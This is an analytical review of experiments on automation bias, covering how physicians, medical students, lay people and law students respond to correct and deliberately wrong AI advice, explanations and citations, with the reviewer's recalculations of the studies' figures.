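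Accuracy also misses most of the ways wrong advice could have influenced physicians. A physician who first diagnosed a case of Lyme disease as "psoriasis" and then switched to the AI's "eczema" was wrong both times, so their accuracy did not change. Lay people had only two options, so when the AI was wrong, their accuracy shows how often they followed it. Testing physicians' resistance to wrong advice requires counting how often they adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis. Xu and colleagues collected the answers needed for this count but report accuracy instead, along with some examples of physicians who followed a wrong prediction.

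The physicians seem to have been hard to persuade in general. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, but after seeing its advice they ranked the right diagnosis first in only about a third. They included it among their three diagnoses in about 60%, so they often took the suggestion without ranking it first. This is under-reliance, and people who discount all advice will resist some wrong advice without recognising that it is wrong. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation reduced the physicians' gain from right advice by an estimated 10 points and improved their results with wrong advice by 2.8 points. Neither difference was significant. If the estimates are right, the explanations made physicians more sceptical of the AI overall, and there is little sign that they helped physicians tell good advice from bad.

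There are also some doubts about the sample. The physicians had six years of experience on average, less than half as much as the radiologists in the previous section. The researchers recruited them partly through online networks. The statistical tables also include an "under 18" age group, presumably a recording error.

### What the medical students add

Physicians and lay people had different tasks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of expertise. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They counted a participant as fully deferential if the person was wrong on every case where the AI was wrong. After adjustment for age, experience and other traits, the share of fully deferential people was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin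 disease.

This is an improvement because it removes the difference in tasks, but the measure suits the lay task much better than the medical one. It counts people as fully deferential if they answer incorrectly in both cases where the AI gave wrong advice. A lay person who ignored the AI completely would have had about a 9% chance of doing this, so the label usually does indicate deference among lay people. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time and ignores the AI would be labeled fully deferential 78% of the time.

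Differences in knowledge can therefore look like differences in deference. Suppose the students were right 8% of the time unaided (an invented figure) and everyone in both groups ignored the AI. If each participant saw two wrong AI predictions, about 85% of the students and 78% of the physicians would count as fully deferential. That gap is nearly as large as the one Xu and colleagues found.

The same problem affects the finding that deferential people did worse before they saw any advice. Deferential physicians scored 19.4 points lower, and Xu and colleagues take this to mean that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. That may be true, but the definition of deferential partly guarantees the result, because it excludes anyone who knows enough to be right when the AI is wrong.

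The data also don't show a steady effect of experience. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, claims that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". In the preprint, people with 10 to 20 years of experience were less often deferential than those with one to three years, but people with 5 to 10 years or more than 20 were not clearly different. The comparison combines all four presentations, so it can't show whether students are especially vulnerable to written reasons. Testing that requires deliberately misleading explanations, which other researchers have tried with students.

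### Advice before or after the first answer

Among physicians who saw written explanations, the share who were fully deferential was 19 points higher in the AI-first group than in the human-first group. After adjustment for the physicians' characteristics and decision time, this raw difference fell to 12.1 points, with an interval from −4.4 to 28.6, so it could be due to chance. Columbia DBMI presents the 19-point difference as the weak point in physicians' resistance. Among physicians who saw only the prediction, the order made almost no difference.

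Lay people were also deferential more often when the advice came first, by 8.4 points on average, but this difference was not significant after adjustment either. The effect of order on lay people was, if anything, slightly smaller with written explanations than with the other presentations. It appeared larger with written explanations only among the physicians, for whom the measure of deference is least reliable.

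Final accuracy was about the same in both orders. The human-first group was 0.5 points more accurate among lay people and 2.0 points less accurate among physicians, and both differences could easily have arisen by chance. Xu and colleagues still call their findings "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. The direction of the results is consistent with the concern that human-first experiments understate over-reliance in AI-first work, but the evidence is too weak to support a design rule.

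The AI-first group also provides a small test of whether people can disregard advice they have already seen. When the advice disappeared and participants reviewed their answers, average accuracy rose by 0.2 points among lay people and 2.3 points among physicians, but neither change was significant.

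## Wrong advice given deliberately to trained physicians and medical students

The physicians in the skin study had few correct answers that wrong advice could have changed, so their apparent resistance to it is hard to judge. Physicians in a Pakistani trial had many more. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's group at Lahore University of Management Sciences ran the trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in *NEJM AI* in 2026 as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

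For each case, the physicians could consult a recommendation from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, as well as their usual references. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and the other half to unaltered recommendations. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

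Both groups therefore had written advice that differed only in correctness. The trial measures the effect of wrong advice on physicians, but it can't show whether the accompanying reasons made that advice more or less dangerous.

### How far the scores fell

The main score covered much more than the final diagnosis. AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), an earlier registration of the trial, sets out the scoring. Physicians listed three possible diagnoses for each case and earned one point for each plausible diagnosis, plus up to two points for findings that supported it and up to two for findings against it. They could earn two more points for their leading diagnosis and two for each of three next steps.

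Physicians given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% on the composite score, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The gap was larger for the share of cases with the right leading diagnosis, which was 90.5% in the first group and 76.1% in the second, or 18.3 points after adjustment (10.0 to 26.6). The composite gap was probably smaller because a physician who put the wrong disease first could still earn points for listing the right one second and ordering sensible tests.

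These averages appear to cover all six cases, although only three had errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points on each altered case. Only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted the model, according to the journal digest NEJM Clinician. If the errors affected only the physicians who consulted it, they lowered those physicians' scores on those cases by about 40 points.

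Some of that loss would have occurred even if nobody had believed the errors, because the comparison group had good advice, while a physician who spotted an error and discarded the recommendation had none. The trial had no group working without AI, but another trial at the same university gives an idea of how much good advice helps.

### The same kind of physicians with an unaltered model

In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to complete up to six cases each. Those with ordinary access to a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2), with no clear difference in time taken.

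This is almost exactly the estimated loss on each altered case in the later trial. Physicians who recognised every planted error and went back to their textbooks might have lost about as much as the physicians in the later trial did. The match could be a coincidence, because scores with good advice were higher in the later trial. Some physicians very probably followed the errors, but the averages can't show how many. The researchers would need to report how often each group named the planted diagnosis.

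The 27.5-point gain is also far larger than the two-point difference in the American trial described in the first section, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). The American physicians had no comparable course, but they also scored 74% without the model, while the Pakistani physicians scored 42.6% and so had much more room to improve. The training therefore may not account for the larger gain.

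The model alone outscored the Pakistani physicians who used it by 11.5 points, so even trained users did not make full use of it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, however, students with a language model outscored both unaided students and the model alone.

### The limits of AI literacy training

Every physician in both Pakistani trials had taken a course, so neither trial measured the effect of training. The trial with planted errors is evidence that 20 hours of instruction doesn't make physicians immune to wrong advice. The instruction may still have reduced the damage, but testing that would require randomly assigning some physicians to go without it.

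*Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* describes a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which briefer, standard warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong made no meaningful difference to medical students' diagnoses. Those students already gave its feedback unusually little weight, which may explain why the warnings had little effect.

A sceptical attitude may not protect physicians from wrong advice either. In one experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, most physicians gave more doses of a drug to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it. Their views on the AI's reliability and on AI in general made no difference.

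Training can teach physicians that a model is sometimes wrong, but not which of its recommendations are wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained physicians recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a rating of each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had been trained, so something in these cues helped beyond the training.

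### The same advice with and without an explanation

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Wuhan with 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years, who made 3,855 paid decisions. Each student worked through 15 scenarios with five possible answers. GPT-4o produced all the advice, including the wrong answers. Random card draws decided whether a student saw the advice alone or with a written explanation, and whether the advice was a single recommendation or a set of probabilities.

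In this human-first procedure, students divided 100% across the five options before seeing the advice and again afterwards. They earned 2 yuan minus the sum of the squared differences between their probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option and 0 for the others). Complete certainty paid 2 yuan if right and nothing if wrong, while 20% on every option paid 1.20 yuan. Under this rule, students can expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. "Accuracy" below means the probability they gave to the right answer.

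Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right, from 87.4% to 93.7%, and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong, from 14.3% to 9.4%. By the break-even formula, explanations raise average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 44% of the time (4.9/11.2). The AI was right 73% of the time, so the explanations raised average accuracy by 3.3 points. The threshold would be only 62% even with the smallest gain and the largest loss inside the two confidence intervals. But the explanations do net harm if losing a right answer does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as gaining one does good.

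*AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated draft of the same work by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, which would put the threshold at 52%. The draft states a net gain of 3.2 points, but its figures imply 1.9. The figures in the December 2025 version are consistent with each other, so they are the better ones to use.

The loss was measured using very few pieces of wrong advice. The number of decisions implies that every student saw the same 15 scenarios, with right advice on 11 and wrong advice on four. The study's confidence intervals account for differences between students, but they don't show how students would respond to four other mistakes.

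### Who lost right answers

The average loss was 4.9 points, but it was much larger among students whose first choice was right. The table shows the average probability that students finally gave to the right answer.

| First choice and advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Student right, AI right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Student wrong, AI right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Student right, AI wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
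| Student wrong, AI wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The second and third rows closely resemble relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, but use probabilities instead of final answers. Explanations improved the result in the second row by about 14 points and worsened the result in the third by about the same amount. However, students had already moved a long way towards the wrong answer without any explanation, so the wrong advice itself did most of the harm and the explanations added to it.

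The overall loss was small because the students had few right answers to abandon when the AI was wrong. The averages imply that their first choice was right in about 60% of decisions where the AI was right, but in only about 30% of those where it was wrong. GPT-4o tended to make mistakes on scenarios that students also found hard.

A more skilled group would start with more correct answers that wrong explanations could overturn. If explanations swayed doctors who are right 90% of the time exactly as they swayed these students, the AI would have to be right about 87% of the time for the explanations to help. Experienced doctors may be harder to sway, and then the threshold would depend on whether they resist wrong explanations more than right ones.

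Khanna and colleagues also estimated how accurate students thought the AI was from how far they moved towards its answer. With explanations, students acted as if the AI were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues stress in their abstract that the first figure is 15.2 points above the AI's true accuracy. But students without explanations already acted as if the AI were 83.9% accurate when it was right, so the explanations account for only 4.3 of those points. Explanations added nearly as much, 3.3 points, when the AI was wrong. Students also became more certain of their answers, whether the AI was right or wrong.

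### Showing probabilities and withholding explanations

Khanna and colleagues expected that probabilities, such as 70% for one diagnosis and 30% for another, would protect students from wrong explanations. They report the opposite, with explanations causing a loss of 6.6 points when students saw probabilities and 3.1 when they saw a single recommendation. The gap between those losses is about the size of its standard error, so it is weak evidence of any difference.

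A simpler reading of the result is that explanations removed part of the advantage of showing probabilities. When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities answered correctly 18.2% of the time without an explanation and 11.6% with one. For students who saw a single recommendation, the figures were 10.4% and 7.3%. Students who saw both probabilities and an explanation therefore still did slightly better than those who saw only a single recommendation. The drawback of showing probabilities was that students followed the AI less when it was right.

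Khanna and colleagues recommend giving explanations only to less competent users. Their welfare table lists a gain of 4.7 points for this policy and 3.3 for explaining the advice to everyone, but the 4.7 points is the gain among the less competent half alone. If the other half see no explanations and gain nothing, the average gain is about 2.3 points, so explaining to everyone does better on the paper's own estimates. The dollar values are unreliable too. The paper values the 3.3-point gain at $1.82 billion a year, but 500 million diagnoses at $11,000 per error would make it about $180 billion.

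The main evidence for withholding explanations from stronger students comes from those who were often right but unsure of themselves. When the AI was wrong, they did 12.4 points worse with explanations. The comparison was exploratory, though, and students who are often right have more room to do worse.

### Misleading explanations written on purpose

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested explanations they had written to mislead. Their 111 students, in three groups of 37, had not yet begun their main hospital placements. Each student answered 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with no explanation, a correct explanation or a misleading one. Solan (2026) gives each group's results in a news report on the trial.

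| Group | Right answers | Wrong answers that matched the option the misleading explanation promoted | Average confidence, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 21% | 25% | 1.42 |
| Correct explanation | 23% | 30% | 1.90 |
| Misleading explanation | 9% | 70% | 1.92 |

Misleading explanations cut the odds of a right answer to about a third. They also raised confidence as much as correct explanations did, and students who saw them were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers. On the questions with the most persuasive misleading explanations, 82% of students who saw the explanation chose the option it supported, compared with 18% of those who saw no explanation.

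Such explanations often combined accurate premises with a flawed conclusion. In an invented example, a 60-year-old man with high blood pressure has sudden, tearing chest pain that spreads to his back. His blood pressure is much lower in one arm than in the other, and his heart tracing has the pattern of a blocked coronary artery. He has an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, and the tear has reached the opening of an artery that supplies the heart.

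A misleading explanation could contain four true statements: high blood pressure is a risk factor for a heart attack, the pain began suddenly, the tracing has the pattern of a blocked coronary artery, and a clot is the usual cause of that pattern. It could then end with the conclusion that the man has a clot and needs a drug to dissolve it. That drug could make him bleed to death.

The error in the explanation is that it omits the back pain and the difference between the arms, so a doctor who checks each statement against the notes will find nothing false. To catch the error, the doctor has to set the explanation aside, reread the patient's notes and ask which findings the proposed diagnosis doesn't account for.

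Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations do more harm than correct ones do good. Their results show that false explanations harmed these students' performance on these questions, but the comparison with correct explanations is doubtful. Students in the misleading group chose the wrong option that the explanation promoted in about 64% of all their answers (70% of the 91% that were wrong). Students shown correct explanations scored 23%, but they should have scored far higher if those explanations had been as persuasive and had pointed as clearly to the right option. Perhaps the misleading explanations came close to naming an option, while the correct ones only discussed the medicine.

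The questions were also extremely hard for these students, who scored 21% without help, about what guessing among five options would produce. They had little knowledge to check either kind of explanation against. Unlike the Wuhan experiment, the trial can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the answer, because a misleading explanation comes with a wrong answer.

### Whether planted errors exaggerate the danger

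The recommendations were wrong half the time for one group in Lahore, and the misleading explanations were wrong on every question. A model in ordinary use is unlikely to be wrong that often, so the average loss in these experiments doesn't carry over to practice. If a wrong recommendation lowers the score on a case by 28 points, as estimated above for the Lahore trial, a model that is wrong in 5% of cases would lower the average score by 1.4 points, far less than the 27.5 points that trained physicians gained from ordinary access.

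Planted errors may also exaggerate the harm each error does. An experimenter can put a mistake into an easy case that most physicians would have got right, whereas GPT-4o's own mistakes in Wuhan fell mostly on scenarios that the students got wrong anyway. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* reports on X-ray software whose errors arose naturally. The software led junior doctors to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5%. It isn't a language model, so these figures don't measure the effect of written reasons.

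However, each error could be more dangerous when errors are rarer, because people who see few mistakes have less reason to look for them. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists first read 10 mammograms with correct suggestions, which established the system's credibility. Suggestions for 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The radiologists might have been warier if the wrong suggestions had come at the start, but the experiment didn't test this because everyone saw the correct suggestions first.

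Experiments could also look too reassuring because their working conditions differ from those in practice. Physicians in the Lahore trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and no patients waiting. The trial's registration lists time pressure, fatigue at the end of long shifts and financial incentives to work quickly as conditions that can worsen automation bias. Of these, the experiment included only mild time pressure.

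## Dermatologists asked whether the citations support the answer

The medical students who read misleading explanations had little besides the question to check them against. A tool that shows its sources also lets the reader compare its answer with the passages it cites. To study how well this works, Chanda and colleagues built CORA, a retrieval-augmented system for dermatology, and asked 46 physicians to rate its citations before deciding whether to follow its answers.

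### How CORA finds its sources

For the physician study, CORA searched 72 European guidelines on skin disease and a standard textbook. The researchers had divided these texts into short passages and converted each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. CORA handles a question in five steps.

1. A language model, Qwen3, chooses which part of the library to search and may split the question into two or three narrower ones.
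2. The search returns the 50 passages closest in meaning.
3. Qwen3 labels these passages sufficient or insufficient for answering the question. If they are insufficient, it lists what is missing, rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds.
4. A ranking program sorts everything found and keeps the best ten passages.
5. A second language model, Llama-4 Scout, chooses an answer and lists the passages it used. Its instructions are to use nothing else.

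On these multiple-choice questions, Llama-4 returned only an option letter and the passage numbers, so the physicians saw an answer with sources but no written rationale.

The third step excluded more than half of the 4,855 exam questions, because Qwen3 found sufficient passages for only 2,207. The physicians' questions all came from those 2,207. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and for about a fifth of these, at least two of the three found no citation that supported CORA's answer, even though Qwen3 had judged the passages sufficient.

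The fifth step doesn't guarantee that the answer came from the sources. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that a model can answer from what it learned in training and cite a plausible source it didn't use. Llama-4 probably knew most of these answers already, since retrieval raised its accuracy on the exam questions by only 1.4 percentage points, compared with 10.9 points on questions drawn from case reports published after its training.

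### The count of 736 decisions

The physicians came from 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years of experience after residency. Each answered 16 questions in a human-first procedure. Before giving a final answer, they rated whether each passage CORA cited contained enough information to support CORA's answer. The software highlighted relevant sentences. It also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that a source's reputation would not affect the ratings.

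The physicians' first answers were right in 521 of 736 decisions (70.8%). They then corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, which left 608 right (82.6%). The following breakdown is calculated from the published counts.

| First answer and CORA's answer | Decisions | Finally right |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right, CORA right | 473 | 467 |
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 | 110 |
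| Physician right, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Physician wrong, CORA wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All decisions | 736 | 608 |

Relative AI reliance was therefore 110 of 171 (64.3%), and relative self-reliance was 31 of 48 (64.6%). CORA was right in 644 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have scored about five points higher by accepting every answer.

CORA was wrong in 17 of the 23 cases where physicians abandoned a right answer. In the other six, CORA had also given the right answer. Those six changes may have been slips, or weak citations may have made the physicians doubt their answers.

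### When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer

Both reliance measures differed sharply according to whether the physician had found at least one supportive citation.

| First answer and CORA's answer | Finally right, supportive citation found | Finally right, none found |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

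Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they found no support.

Chanda and colleagues point out that a source can cover the right disease and drug without containing the evidence that would settle the question. In an invented example, a model recommends the antibiotic doxycycline for a pregnant woman who has rosacea with pimples on her face. It cites a real passage, which accurately states that doxycycline reduces the pimples of rosacea. But the passage doesn't mention pregnancy, and doctors generally avoid giving doxycycline to pregnant women because it can stain the child's teeth. A physician who asks only whether the passage recommends the drug for the disease will rate it as supportive.

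This is a form of misgrounding, which also occurs in legal research tools. Such partial support is common. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models support their clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. Depending on the model, the quotations fully supported 33.8% to 79.0% of the claims that had them. For most models, they at least partly supported the vast majority of these claims.

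The physicians' ratings gave some indication of whether CORA was right. The published percentages imply that physicians found a supportive citation for about 81% of CORA's right answers and half of its wrong ones. But CORA was often right even when they found no support. In 75 of these cases, the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right. CORA was right in 50 of the 75. The physicians mostly kept their own answers, of which 23 were right and 33 were wrong.

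Physicians who judged that the citations supported CORA's answer were more willing to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. They switched to CORA's right answer 77% of the time, but they also abandoned their own right answer 65% of the time.

Chanda and colleagues blame a display that makes wrong answers look well supported, and write that "the failure is not in physicians' judgement of citations". This is hard to reconcile with their view that no source could have supported a wrong answer. If that view is right, half of the ratings on wrong answers were mistaken. But some of those ratings may have been correct, because an exam's answer key can be out of date, and a current guideline could then support an answer that the researchers scored as wrong.

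### What the ratings cannot establish

Chanda and colleagues write in their abstract that perceived support "increased adoption of correct advice" and lowered resistance to wrong advice. The study can't show either effect, because physicians' ratings of support weren't randomly assigned. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have rated its sources more generously. Uncertainty could also explain the link, since physicians who were less sure of their own answers may have been readier both to see support in a passage and to switch to CORA's answer. The researchers told physicians to judge support separately from correctness, but that instruction can't rule out either explanation.

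The groups are small too. The 95% confidence interval for keeping a right answer runs from 17% to 53% with perceived support and from 79% to 100% without it. The intervals are far enough apart that chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are imprecise and observational.

No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the 11.8-point gain in accuracy can't be credited to the sources. Some of it may have come from seeing the question a second time. In a urology trial summarised in *Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care*, physicians trusted a tool with linked sources more than they trusted ChatGPT, but the tool's recommendations were also correct more often (73% compared with 50%), so the extra trust may have been deserved.

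Physicians may also disagree about what counts as support. Chanda and colleagues found only low to moderate agreement on individual citations. Agreement was even lower on a related question in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), in which 149 US physicians compared answers from four AI tools. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, their agreement was 9% on which answer was easier to verify and between 23% and 38% on accuracy and the other qualities. However, two-thirds of the physicians were assigned to see answers without citations, which probably made verifiability harder to judge.

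Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle the causal question. Researchers would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only match the topic, or with no passages at all.

### A randomised test of explanations and sources

An experiment with the general public comes closer to this design. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight questions with two possible answers, each with a prepared reply from a fictional AI system. Half of the replies were wrong. They kept the answer in each reply the same and randomly varied whether the reply included a written explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

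The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with the AI.

| Reply | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer with explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer with sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer with both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with bare wrong answers more than with bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. The question about Brazil, for example, asks whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live there. The answer is no, but Brazil is large enough that yes seems plausible.

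Explanations raised people's agreement with right answers by 11.0 points and with wrong answers by 4.6 points. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points, which was not statistically significant, and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10.0 points. Explanations here thus persuaded people whether or not the answer was right, while sources helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

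Adding an explanation to a reply that already had sources undid most of the protection the sources gave. Agreement with wrong answers rose from 68.2% to 76.9%, while agreement with right answers rose by 6.5 points. By the break-even formula, the added explanation raises average accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time (8.7/15.2). For an accurate model, showing both gives the highest average accuracy, but users accept more wrong answers than with sources alone.

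These results seem to conflict with those of Chanda and colleagues, but the two studies used different kinds of sources. Kim and colleagues took theirs from an AI search engine and found them real, relevant and mostly accurate. Someone who opened a population page for Brazil could see that the AI was wrong, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with the links. CORA instead supplied passages that Llama-4 had listed in support of its own answer. Sources are most useful for catching errors when they contain information that could contradict the answer, and passages selected to support the answer may not contain any.

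Kim and colleagues also looked at explanations that contradicted themselves, which arose naturally in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. In the Brazil question, the wrong reply was "yes", but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million, roughly half the continent's total of about 430 million. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions weren't assigned at random, and the three questions may have differed in other ways, so the contradictions may not account for the whole gap.

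### Whether people open the sources

The physicians in the CORA study had to rate every passage before they could continue. The experiment by Kim and colleagues had no such requirement, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. Participants opened at least one source in 25.8% of the replies that had any. They opened sources slightly less often when there was also an explanation, but that difference could be due to chance.

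Other studies found even less checking. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. They checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, and a check only required holding the mouse over a citation number to reveal a web address. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students were asked to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even so, they clicked on or hovered over fewer than a quarter of each chatbot's references.

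People report more checking than these studies recorded. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users, and about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time. Reviewing the chatbot's sources was among the most commonly reported methods. One interviewee treated a link as proof that checking had already happened, because "it makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

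If many people reason this way, citations should increase trust in an answer even when nobody opens them. Ding and colleagues found this effect, and one citation raised trust as much as five. They add in their abstract that even randomly chosen citations increased trust, and Chanda and colleagues repeat this claim, but the tests in the main text don't establish it. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. The only direct comparison between random citations and none covered answers whose citations people had checked, and it found no significant difference in trust.

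Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer with source icons, a confidence cue, both or neither. Source icons alone did not significantly raise trust compared with showing neither. The experiment measured impressions of a screenshot, so it can't show how people would act on the advice.

Opening a source helps, but less than one might expect. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, when the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The people who opened a source chose to do so and may have been more careful anyway.

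The layout of the sources may affect how people use them. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, randomly assigned 372 people to four layouts for an essay-writing task. As the number of citations grew, people who saw the sources in a sidebar wrote essays that scored higher for critical thinking than people who used the other layouts. An automated system scored the essays. Every participant had to cite at least four sources, so it is unclear whether a sidebar would lead a hurried doctor to open any.

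## Experiments with law students and tests of legal research tools

Legal research tools also give citations with their answers, and lawyers are supposed to read what they cite. But most experiments on legal work compare people with and without AI, so they can't isolate the effect of a tool's reasons. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), the first randomised trial of this kind, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

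### A research tool, a reasoning model or no AI

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave upper-level law students two newer kinds of tool. One was Vincent AI, a legal research product that uses retrieval-augmented generation. The other was OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. It had no legal database to search.

*New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025) reports that the 127 students each completed six tasks, such as writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit). They did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, in random combinations. According to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, the students were first trained on the tools and did the tasks in October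 2024. In *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, Clio, which now sells Vincent, gives the number of students in the published article as 137.

Students produced better work with AI on four of the six tasks. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports gains of about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent. Students also finished five of the six tasks sooner, by 12% to 28% with o1-preview and 14% to 37% with Vincent.

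Schwarcz and colleagues report larger productivity gains, of 50% to 130% in the published abstract and up to 140% in the working paper. These gains are hard to reconcile with the averages. Even if o1-preview's largest quality gain and largest time saving had occurred on the same task, quality per hour would have risen by only 78% (1.28/0.72). Averaging each student's ratio might explain the difference, because a few very fast students would raise that average. A law firm would do better to base its plans on the time savings.

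Both tools mainly improved how the work read, making it clearer, better organised and more professional, and o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three tasks. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, except that o1-preview made students more accurate when analysing a single document, the complaint. A partner reviewing this work might therefore have checked it less closely because it was more polished, even though it was not reliably more accurate.

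The researchers also counted hallucinations, such as invented cases and facts. They found 11 in the work done with o1-preview and 3 in the work done with Vincent. The working-paper abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering* describes the number without AI as roughly the same as with Vincent. Vincent's maker at the time, vLex, claimed in its press release *Ready for Primetime* that Vincent did better than the unaided students.

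If 127 students completed every task, each condition produced 254 pieces of work, so hallucinations were uncommon even with o1-preview. Two equally error-prone tools would produce a split at least as uneven as 3 and 11 about 6% of the time, so the difference is moderate evidence that retrieval helped. The counts cover only errors left in the finished work, so they don't measure how many errors each tool made or how many the students caught.

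### Early help and late revision

Schwarcz and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota, led by Nicholas Bednar, then tested whether using AI weakens a student's own reasoning, and released the results in April 2026. About 100 upper-level students worked on an unfamiliar topic, restrictions that stay attached to goods after a sale. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the four tasks.

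1. Students had up to 75 minutes to write a memo that drew a single legal rule out of five sources.
2. They answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without the sources.
3. They had up to 60 minutes to write a second memo, which applied the rule to a client's problem. They could consult their first memo.
4. They revised the second memo in 20 minutes.

Half of the students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first task. None used AI for the second or third, and all used Gemini for the fourth.

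According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, students who used Gemini at the start wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better, and took less time. They also wrote better second memos after losing access to Gemini, although the researchers had predicted that they would do worse. In the American Arbitration Association podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz attributes this to a better understanding of the rule, because the advantage disappears after adjusting for the quality of the first memo.

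A simpler explanation is that students who had used Gemini were working from better notes. The students had their first memos beside them as they wrote the second, and Gemini had helped that group write theirs. Better notes could have produced a better second memo, and the same statistical result, without any better understanding. The closed-book questions tested understanding more cleanly, but six questions are a coarse measure, and the advantage the researchers emphasise is on the memo. The researchers had also told the Gemini group to read the sources, check the output against them and ask follow-up questions, so the result may not hold for people who skip those steps.

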